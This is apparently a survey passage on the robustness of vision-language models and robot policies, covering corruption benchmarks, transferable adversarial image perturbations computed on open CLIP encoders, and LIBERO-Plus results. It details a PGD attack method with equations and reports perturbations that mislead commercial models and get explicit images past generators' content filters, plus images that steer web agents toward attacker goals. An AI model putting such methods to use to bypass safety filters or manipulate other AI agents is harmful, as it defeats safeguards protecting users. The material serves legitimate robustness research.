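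Robustness results also depend on the choice of questions. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models give the same answer to many benchmark questions whatever happens to the image, and that mild corruption sometimes even raises accuracy. It tests 13 VLMs under 19 corruptions, using questions that are sensitive to corruption, and measures how the answer probabilities shift. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks probably overstate how robust models are on images where corruption affects the answer.

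### Whether larger models do better

ImageNet-C's makers also introduced a summary score, the mean corruption error (mCE), and Saxena and colleagues adapted it. For each corruption $c$, one adds up a model's error rates $E$ over the severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for a weak reference model:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E^{\text{model}}_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}$$

The mCE is the average over all 49 corruptions, and lower is better. The reference model on MMBench is Gemma-3-12B. The last column below gives each model's error rate on clean pictures divided by Gemma's, and is not part of the benchmark.

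| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Settings with a severe loss (%) | mCE (%) | Clean error relative to Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 3.8 | 77.5 | 79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 5.3 | 70.8 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 3.8 | 62.9 | 63 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 9.8 | 98.3 | 93 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 8.3 | 81.2 | 74 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 9.0 | 92.0 | 91 |
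| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 4.5 | 79.2 | 78 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 4.5 | 78.2 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 8.3 | 100 | 100 |

The largest Qwen model has by far the lowest mCE because it makes fewer mistakes on all images, corrupted or not. Its mCE of 62.9% is nearly identical to its clean error relative to Gemma's, 63%. Most of the other models show the same pattern. Effective robustness was meant to distinguish this kind of general accuracy from robustness.

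The share of settings with a severe loss, meaning a fall of more than a tenth of the model's clean accuracy, hardly changes with model size. Qwen's smallest and largest models both have 3.8%, and Molmo's two models both have 4.5%. The differences between families are larger. Strong shot noise, the graininess of pictures taken in dim light, lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points but the Qwen models' by only 5.1. Strong pixelation lowered the InternVL models' accuracy by 13.0 points, compared with 6.1 for Qwen. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli likewise found that larger models did not always do better. For a robot that works in poor light, the model family seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

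These results don't settle what happens at much larger scale. The biggest model in the table has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, so it is a weak test of the effect of size. Saxena and colleagues also tested no closed models, the kind that Leet and colleagues put in direct control of robot arms.

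## Perturbations computed on open encoders that mislead commercial models

Computing a perturbation normally requires the model's weights, which the companies behind the strongest VLMs keep private. In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed that attackers can use public CLIP encoders instead. They altered photographs slightly until CLIP matched them to a different subject, then gave the altered photographs to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and models from Google's Gemini 3 family. On many tasks, these models also reported the false subject.

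### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker cannot see the target model's weights or system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), but chooses the image and, in some tasks, the accompanying question. An attack succeeds only if the model's answer serves the attacker's purpose and the image still looks right to the people who see it, which for most tasks means it looks ordinary.

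Zhang and colleagues plan each attack by imagining a "perception oracle", an attacker who can show people one picture and the model another. If the oracle would fail, no perturbation can work. For example, a model with web access that is asked who died today will not name Elon Musk, whatever picture it receives, because no picture makes that an honest answer. But suppose people see a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death while the model sees a portrait of Musk. When asked "who is it?", the model answers "Elon Musk", and people take this to be the billionaire in the headline. To plan an attack on a robot this way, an attacker would look for a false scene that makes a properly working controller do something harmful.

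### Moving an image's embedding towards a target

The attack pushes the embedding of the source image, which people see, towards the embedding of a target image. With $K$ public encoders $f_1,\dots,f_K$, it looks for

$$\max_{x}\; S(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f_k(x),\,f_k(x_{\text{target}})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_{\text{source}}\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Zhang and colleagues usually set $\epsilon$, the largest permitted change to any pixel value, to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%. The target can also be a phrase.

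The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the similarity. Taking only its sign moves every value by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original. (Here the method climbs, although its name comes from descending an error.)

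In a toy example, the image has four pixel values, $x=(100, 120, 90, 110)$, and the encoder is linear, $f(x)=Wx$. If $v$ is the target's embedding and a plain dot product replaces the cosine, the similarity is $v\cdot Wx=g\cdot x$, where $g=W^{\top}v$. With $g=(0.5,\,-0.2,\,0.1,\,-0.4)$, the similarity starts at −9. The gradient is $g$, so a step of size 1 raises the first and third values by 1 and lowers the other two by 1, giving $(101, 119, 91, 109)$ and a similarity of −7.8. The gain of 1.2 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$. With $\epsilon=8$, eight steps bring the similarity to 0.6. A ninth would take every value past its limit, and the projection would undo it.

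Real encoders are not linear, so the gradient changes and the attacker must recompute it after every step. Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 steps per image, and most of the benefit came in the first 10,000. They also randomly transformed the image during these steps so that the perturbation would not depend on one exact alignment of pixels.

### Random noise and the nearest error

The toy model also shows why a model can tolerate noise and still fail under attack. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If all of them had weights of the same size, an attacker could make every change push the output the same way, and the effects would add up. Random changes of equal size mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of values. The attacker's combined changes would have about 388 times the effect of typical random ones.

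Ordinary networks are not linear, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, drew on a theorem that holds for any model. Take a picture and add Gaussian noise, an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each value. Let $\mu$, below one half, be the share of these noisy copies that the model misreads. Let $d$ be the straight-line distance from a noisy copy to the nearest image that the model gets wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives

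$$\mathrm{median}(d)\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the curve to its left.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The noise in a 224 by 224 colour image then has a length of about $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}=38.8$. If the model misreads 1% of noisy copies, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, so at least half of the copies lie within $2.33\sigma\approx0.23$ of an error. The noise is more than 160 times as long as that distance. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 would alter each value by about 0.15 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which is too little to see.

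This happens because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so a flat cut that removes even 1% of the surface must pass very near the centre. The bound is exact when the errors fill one side of such a cut. For an error region of any other shape, the median distance is the same or smaller.

The theorem concerns noisy copies, but an attacker usually starts from the clean picture. For a linear model, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is exactly $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. For other models it has to be measured, and Ford and colleagues found that image classifiers mostly came close to the linear prediction. For example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

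A high error rate under noise therefore guarantees that errors are close by, but a low rate does little to guarantee that they are far away. For the median distance to reach even 1.0 in the example above, the model could misread no more than about one noisy copy in $10^{23}$, a rate too low for any test with random noise to confirm. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, training on noisy images also increased the distance to the nearest error, so robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial attacks tend to improve together. This improvement may have a limit, since *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses limits that apply even to a classifier with no errors on ordinary test images.

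Zhang and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8 levels, which permits a total change of length up to 12.2, about 50 times the distance in the example. They needed a larger change because they wanted to cause one particular error in a model whose gradients they could not compute.

### Success rates by model and task

Two of the experiments compare several models. In the first, Zhang and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 landing and the September 11 attacks, and perturbed each towards the embedding of the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether the event was real. In the second, they perturbed portraits of ten celebrities and politicians towards one another, in 90 pairings, and asked who the person was.

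| Model | Calls the real event fake (%) | Names the attacker's chosen person (%) | Fails to name the real person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
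| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |

The first column is based on only 40 answers per model, so Claude's 37.5% is 15 answers. The last two columns show how much harder a targeted attack is. Hiding a person's identity nearly always worked, but getting Gemini 3.1 Pro to output the name the attacker chose worked in fewer than a quarter of cases. Pairs of the same gender worked better than mixed pairs, which suggests that the attack is easier when the source already resembles the target.

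Content filters were easier to get past. Three image generators refused to make cartoon versions of ten explicit photographs. Zhang and colleagues then perturbed the photographs so that open encoders would represent them more like pictures of dolls or teddy bears. The generators accepted 70% to 100% of the new requests, depending on the generator and the target, and the cartoons still showed the explicit content. The perturbation had evidently changed how the system classified the photographs without removing the explicit content from the data the generator copied.

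Zhang and colleagues also tested tasks closer to everyday advice. They perturbed a photograph of a $50 watch so that models would mistake it for a Rolex. Every model they tested had originally recommended a $440 Casio over the watch, but recommended the watch after the change. They also perturbed an image of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, so that models would take it for a prenatal supplement. Five models called it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave the correct warning.

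An attacker can test images privately and discard the failures, so these rates probably understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. But the perturbations can be visible. Targeted attacks on identity almost never worked with a budget of 4 levels, and at 8 levels some images show faint patterns that an attentive person might notice. The Roaccutane attack needed 32 levels because the box has printed words on it, which the models read well.

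### An honest answer about the wrong picture

Zhang and colleagues stress that each of these models responded honestly and within its policies to a picture it misperceived. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training cannot help when the request looks harmless to the model. A household robot with a rule against handing knives to children could still hand one over if it mistook the knife for a spoon.

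Models can sometimes detect the tampering. When shown an original and its altered version side by side, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT answered that the two pictures showed different people. When asked which picture had been manipulated, they chose correctly and pointed to the visible noise, but they did not infer from this that the pictures had the same origin.

Long answers can also reveal an attack. When Grok 4.2's output warned against taking the painkiller Tylenol in pregnancy, the explanation mentioned Roaccutane, the attacker's target. Asking for a single sentence removed the mention of Roaccutane.

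### From open models in 2023 to GPT-6 Astra

The method goes back to Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. They computed perturbations on public models such as CLIP, using 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8, then tried them on six open VLMs. They compared matching the image to the embedding of a target sentence with matching it to the embedding of a picture generated from that sentence. Matching the sentence worked much better on CLIP itself, but matching the picture worked much better on other models, which they took as a sign that matching the sentence overfits to the encoder used for the attack.

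The score here is the similarity between a model's answer and the target sentence. For BLIP, a small captioning model, perturbing the image to match a target picture raised the score from 0.450 to 0.755. For LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters, the score rose only from 0.388 to 0.400. Sending LLaVA many slightly different versions of the image and learning from its answers raised the score to 0.542, but this requires repeated access to the model under attack.

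Later methods closed much of this gap. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches a different random crop of the image at each step and uses several encoders together. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, then found that the gradients from two overlapping crops point in almost unrelated directions. They attribute this to vision transformers dividing an image into fixed squares, so that even a small shift changes what each square contains. Averaging the gradients from ten crops at each step keeps what those gradients have in common. The table gives the success rates they report on newer models with a budget of 16.

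| Attack | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6.1 Sol (%) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 method, one CLIP encoder | 0–2 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| M-Attack (2025) | 40 | 40 | 85 |
| M-Attack-V2 (2026), four CLIP encoders | 60 | 61 | 97 |
| M-Attack-V2, with DINOv2 and a small VLM added | 73 | 75 | 99 |

Researchers have already used GPT-6 Astra to control robot arms, so the vulnerability matters beyond chat assistants. The success rates come from 100 image pairs, with answers judged by GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the targets. When a success required the answer to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target picture, the four-encoder attack succeeded on Astra only 20% of the time. A robot told to fetch a particular object depends on the details those keywords describe. With a perturbation budget of 4, all the attacks remained weak on the two GPT models.

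The attack succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-o3, so reasoning over images gave the model little protection. Some of o3's responses mentioned suspicious artefacts but still gave the attacker's answer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows similar failures in the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude models. In one example, all three described an altered picture of a pizza as elephants.

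Some newer models resist attacks better than their predecessors. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested small commercial models with an older attack that alters both a picture and its caption. The attack succeeded 69% of the time against GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but 33% against GPT-5 Nano and 47% against GPT-5 Mini. The fall in the 2023 method's success rate to almost zero also suggests that newer models are more resistant. Stronger attacks have so far reversed most of this decline in success rates.

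### Why misrecognition transfers when image jailbreaks mostly do not

An image jailbreak is a perturbed picture that makes a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Image jailbreaks are much harder to transfer between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) studied more than 40 VLMs and reports that jailbreaks that worked broadly were very hard to find. Transfer partly succeeded only between VLMs that shared a starting point and differed in later training.

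*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this by where an attack acts. Two networks can give identical outputs for every input even if the internal numbers of one are a rotated version of the other's. A change to the input then affects both outputs equally, but the same change to the internal numbers does not, because the rotation changes what those numbers represent. If the first network's output is $w\cdot\phi(x)$ and the rotation is $Q$, an internal change $\delta$ shifts the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and the best $\delta$ against the first network, the second shift is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large as the first. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1.2%, and half the time the shift is in the wrong direction.

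Not every image attack transfers between models. A jailbreak has to steer the language model, which receives the picture only as numbers from the projector. Gupta and colleagues compared several VLMs and found that no two represented the same pictures similarly after the projector. When they computed the jailbreak directly on those numbers, against the language model alone, it did transfer.

A misrecognition attack only has to make an image encoder represent the picture as similar to the target. The victim's own projector and language model then process the encoder's output correctly. Encoders trained on web images have presumably learned many of the same visual concepts, so a pattern that four of them match to a teddy bear has a good chance of matching it for a fifth. Zhang and colleagues found some visible support for this. When they optimised random pixels towards the text "Elon Musk is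 smoking", the result contained a smoking figure and legible fragments of the words.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues looked for such traces in 2023 and found none. They computed their perturbations in far fewer steps, and the perturbations transferred poorly to the larger models. This is consistent with the idea that perturbations transfer when they contain something recognisable, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to test it. Gupta and colleagues also limit their account to VLMs that join an encoder to a language model through a projector, and the closed models may not be built that way.

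They also found that language models fine-tuned from the same original kept very similar internal representations, and that attacks on those representations transferred well between the models. This may matter for robots because robot training often fine-tunes a public VLM in the same way, which may not always change the encoder enough to stop an attack computed on the public original.

### Web agents that act on a false picture

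*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested models that click through websites on their own, so their errors can take effect without a person acting on them. In its 200 tasks, the attacker is a seller or forum member who can alter one image on the page, less than 5% of what the agent sees. The attacker might want the agent to leave a good review for a product before doing what its user asked. Each pixel value in the image could change by at most about 16 levels.

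They measured how often an attack corrupted the captions and how often the agent then carried out the attacker's goal. Some agents used a small open captioning model to describe images for GPT-4o. Attacking that captioner put the attacker's text into 92% of captions, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. With the older GPT-4V, this attack succeeded 67% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, a perturbation computed on four CLIP encoders corrupted 38% of the captions and succeeded in 19% of tasks. Without captions, the same kind of attack succeeded in 10%. In both GPT-4o setups with captions, at least half of the corrupted captions did not lead the agent to carry out the attacker's goal.

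In a separate simulation, Wu and colleagues found that success also depended on the size of the altered image and whether nearby text described the original. Success rates ranged from 13% for a small image with a correct description beside it to 55% for a large image without one. A robot's camera also sees a whole scene, and an attacker may control only one object in it.

Some agents had a second model check the work and order another attempt if needed. When the attack could not reach the checker, this cut the attack's success rate from 31% to 25%. When the checker also saw a corrupted caption, the rate rose to 36%, because the checker sometimes rejected correct work and gave advice that helped the attacker. A robot could have the same problem if its planner and progress monitor rely on the same camera.

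*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) reports a similar test on two open models that shopped in a simulated store. A perturbation computed on four CLIP encoders cut the rate of correct purchases from 90.2% to 33.1% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 98.3% to 84.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. The LLaVA-1.5 result is weak evidence of transfer, because the model's own image encoder was one of the four.

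Qwen's resistance is also uncertain. Paredes La Torre also ran PGD on both models using the models' own weights, and these attacks did less damage than the CLIP attack. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attacks were probably far from the worst case.

### From the image file to the camera

All of these attackers changed an image file that the model then received almost intact. Zhao, Pang and colleagues named this as a limitation in 2023 and expected the question of physical attacks to arise with robots and driving systems. An attacker without access to a robot's software has to work through its camera. One with access could recreate the digital conditions by altering frames inside the software, but might find it simpler to change the robot's commands.

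Printing would be the first difficulty, because a perturbation of 8 levels consists of faint differences between neighbouring pixels, and ink spreads and shifts colours by amounts that may be larger. Distance would then blur whatever survived printing. If one camera pixel covers a three-by-three block of printed pixels whose changes of plus or minus 8 are independent, their average is typically below 3. Averaging would weaken smoother patterns less. Dim light lowers contrast, and a pattern reduced from 8 levels to 4 would be at the strength where targeted attacks on commercial models nearly stopped working.

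The effect of viewing angle is harder to predict. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured disagreement between overlapping crops, which suggests that a perturbation made for one alignment could fail if the camera moves slightly. But their remedy, averaging over many crops, also makes an attack less dependent on alignment. Zhang and colleagues report that a screenshot of one of their images misleads reverse image search, so the perturbations survive some processing. However, a screenshot is flat, evenly lit and seen from the front, so this result doesn't test the effect of viewing angle.

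The greatest difference may be that the digital attacker has the finished picture and can refine the perturbation over thousands of steps. A visitor to the kitchen does not know where the arm will be, what else will be on the counter or which frame will decide the next movement. The visitor would need one pattern that works across all those views, and would probably make it conspicuous, as the makers of adversarial patches do.

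## Robot policies under changed cameras, lighting and image noise

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how ten simulated robot policies cope with changes that no attacker designed, which robots also face. Policies that completed about 95% of their tasks under familiar conditions often completed fewer than 30% after a single change. Many newer policies have since been tested on the same benchmark, so its results also show what has improved.

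### Forty tasks and seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues started from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. It has 40 tasks in four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Developers usually train a policy on 50 demonstrations of each task, all recorded from one camera position, and then test it in very similar scenes. Fei and colleagues left the trained policies alone and changed one aspect of the test at a time:

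- **Camera:** they moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, swung it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Robot start:** the arm began with different joint angles.
- **Noise:** they added motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, glass blur or fog to the images, at five strengths.
- **Lighting:** they varied its colour and direction, the highlights and the shadows.
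- **Background:** walls, floors and tabletops got new textures.
- **Layout:** they added unfamiliar objects or moved the target object.
- **Instruction:** a language model reworded the command, so that a plate might become "the flat surface used for holding food".

"Noise" is a loose name here, because the five types do not include the grain that a sensor produces in dim light. The table gives success rates for six of the policies.

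| Policy | Unchanged (%) | Camera | Robot start | Noise | Lighting | Background | Layout | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
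| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

OpenVLA uses only the outside camera, and it almost always failed when that camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that predicts several movements at once, also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. Without the wrist camera, its success rate was 43 percentage points lower when the outside camera moved and 25 points lower under image noise. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its picture doesn't change when the outside camera is moved. The wrist camera didn't help when the arm started from an unusual pose, and the version without it did slightly better.

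A camera that has swung 75 degrees around a table has moved a long way, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller shifts on π0.5, the successor to π0. Moving the camera by up to 5 centimetres and turning it by up to 5 degrees did not lower the policy's success rate. At up to 10 centimetres and 10 degrees, success fell from 96.0% to 82.5%. The camera results in LIBERO-Plus are therefore a better guide to what happens when someone remounts a camera elsewhere than when someone nudges it.

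Real changes also come together, as when a lens fogs up in an unfamiliar room. Let $s_0$ be the success rate in the unchanged scene, $s_a$ and $s_b$ the rates under either change alone, and $s_{ab}$ the rate under both. If each change removed its own share of successes regardless of the other, then

$$s_{ab}=\frac{s_a\,s_b}{s_0}$$

Multiplying the results of separate tests would predict a success rate of 59.7 × 76.7 / 97.1, or about 47%, for OpenVLA-OFT with both a moved camera and noise. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times on each pairing of six kinds of change and found that it consistently succeeded less often than this method predicts. They used narrower versions of some changes, so the 47% only illustrates the method.

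### Blacked-out cameras, moved objects and blank instructions

Several policies lost only about ten points under changed lighting. To find out why, Fei and colleagues replaced the camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was black, but three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks when only the outside camera was black. These policies evidently rely heavily on the wrist view, which changes less when the room's lighting does. They may also have memorised routes from the demonstrations, since the arm sometimes reaches a target that may not be in the wrist camera's view at the start.

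Fei and colleagues also tested the two parts of the layout changes separately. Adding unfamiliar objects barely affected several policies, including π0, but moving the target object caused large drops in performance. The policies seem to have learned where the target usually is instead of how to find it.

The third test replaced the instruction with an empty one. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and its success rate fell a lot only on the Long suite. Fei and colleagues then named a different object in the same scene, asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object. This is probably because the training scene alone was enough to identify the task. If a certain arrangement of groceries always came with "pick up the alphabet soup", the policy could learn the movement from the picture and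 ignore the words. Its good score on reworded instructions is therefore weak evidence that it understands them.

### Which scores improved by late 2026

For the released benchmark, Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants of the tasks and removed those that all or most of their policies solved, so the remaining 10,030 are somewhat harder on average. Most developers train a policy on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and then run it once on each variant.

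In *ConsisX*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report one of the highest scores. They added a pretrained 3D vision model to π0.5 to work out which parts of the outside and wrist views show the same object. *ΔWAM* (2026) instead builds its policy on a video generator. The table compares both with older policies and with a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues trained on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes.

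| Policy | Camera (%) | Robot start | Noise | Lighting | Background | Layout | Instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15.2 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on altered scenes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 89.3 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 77.6 | 85.8 | 79.5 |
| π0.5 | 75.8 | 79.4 | 89.6 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
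| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 58.4 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| ConsisX | 78.2 | 81.2 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 |

The largest gain is on unusual starting poses, where success rose from 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT to 81.2% for ConsisX and 96.2% for ΔWAM. Under noise and layout changes, ConsisX's success rates were about 15 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT's. Success rates under lighting and background changes had less room to improve.

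Camera position is still ConsisX's weakest point. Camera variants make up 16% of the benchmark but about 29% of ConsisX's failures. *ΔWAM* reports even worse camera results on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark for two-armed robots with the same seven kinds of change. π0.5 did best when the camera moved, but its score still fell from 78.4% to 45.6%. The other five policies scored between 19.1% and 30.4%, even though one of them, LingBot-VA, completed 92.1% of the unchanged tasks.

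Training on other viewpoints can remove most of the drop in success caused by camera changes, as the third row of the table shows. The extra demonstrations covered every kind of change except the robot's starting pose, and the policy succeeded only 30.3% of the time when that pose changed. The training viewpoints were also only 5 degrees away from the test viewpoints, so the 92.8% success rate under camera changes doesn't show how well the policy would work with cameras in quite different places.

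Progress has been uneven across policies. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 77.2% with a moved camera, close to the best, but only 53.5% under changed lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds. *X-World* (2026), another policy that draws on video prediction, scored 72.5% on unusual starting poses, far above OpenVLA-OFT, but 16.1 points below it under noise. The paper calls this selective robustness. A buyer who compared only the total scores could choose a policy that does poorly in the conditions of their own workshop.

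A higher total also does not mean that a policy keeps its earlier successes. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) compared one policy before and after reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error. Success rose in all seven categories. The trained policy solved 1,547 variants that it had failed before training, but failed 999 that it had previously solved. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since each variant ran only once.

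The ordinary LIBERO score is now a poor guide to how well a policy handles changed cameras, lighting and image noise. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% on LIBERO and 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus for the same trained model.

### Why the same policy gets different scores

Published scores for a single policy can differ by more than the gains that new methods report. Fei and colleagues measured 13.8% for π0 with a moved camera, but *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun at 61.0%. For π0.5, the camera score is 75.8% in *ConsisX* and 75.4% in *ΔWAM*, but Li and colleagues measured 62.5% when they ran the public version. Differences in the trained weights or in how the software feeds images to the policy could explain these gaps, but the papers do not establish the cause.

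The instructions can also affect the scores. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) explains that, outside the instruction category, the official software tags the robot's command with a description of the change, so a command might end with the camera's new settings. *ELMO* (2026) removes these tags before testing. The tags probably just distract a policy that has never seen them, but a policy trained on tagged examples could use them as hints. Li and colleagues tested their own method both ways, and its camera score averaged 92.4% with the tags and 92.0% without, so the tags made little difference there.

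Some studies also run only part of the benchmark. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,506 variants, 15% of the total. Even on the full set, a camera score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, because it comes from one attempt at each of 1,599 variants. ConsisX's 2.4-point lead over π0.5 in camera score could therefore be partly luck.

ΔWAM's reported total of 87.8% does not match its category scores. The official total is the share of all 10,030 variants that a policy solves, so larger categories count for more. Weighting ΔWAM's seven category scores by the official category sizes gives about 82.8%, which puts it below π0.5 instead of above it. The same calculation for ConsisX reproduces its reported total of 88.0%.

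### A moved table and coloured light on real robots

Li and colleagues tested how well policies control a real UR5e arm after a camera has moved. One depth camera stood on a tripod facing the table, and a second camera was mounted on the arm's wrist. The arm had to put a lemon in a basket, a block in the cup of the same colour, a toy on a shelf, and a slice of toast in a toaster. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each task with the tripod and table in fixed positions. They then moved the tripod, or moved the table and tripod together about 10 centimetres away from the robot, or did both. Each policy had 20 attempts per task and condition.

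Their method estimates how far the camera and the robot's base have moved and corrects for it. This raised average success under the shifts by 36.7 points. With exact measurements, the correction would have raised success by roughly 42 points. A cleaner or a badly parked mobile robot could easily cause the shifts that led to losses of this size. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which moving the robot's base by about 3 centimetres halved a policy's success.

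Changes in lighting and background seem to cause few failures in simulation, but they sharply lowered some scores in a small real-robot test in *ΔWAM*. A robot with a dexterous hand had to move ingredients in a set order. π0.5 scored 0.73 out of 1 for progress under normal light, 0.53 under red light and 0.10 under green light. Replacing the tabletop background also reduced its score to 0.10. On the same task, ΔWAM scored 0.63 under normal light and at least 0.60 in the other three conditions, but when it had to wipe a whiteboard, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.20 with the new background. There were only three attempts per condition, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, π0.5 completes about 95% of simulated tasks under changed lighting, so a fall this large suggests that the simulated lights and textures are milder than some real ones.

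### How small errors grow in a closed loop

A policy that imitates demonstrations is most reliable in the situations that the demonstrator encountered, so one wrong movement makes another more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in familiar situations, and a task takes $T$ steps. In the worst case, every step after the first error is also wrong. The chance of having erred by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, and adding this up over all the steps gives less than $T^2\varepsilon$. If $J$ is the expected cost of a run, with each wrong step costing at most 1, then the policy $\pi$ and the demonstrator $\pi^*$ satisfy

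$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, so the bound doesn't rule out an error at every step. In the actual worst case, a policy that never recovers from its first error would spend an average of 37 steps in error. Its chance of getting through all 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%.

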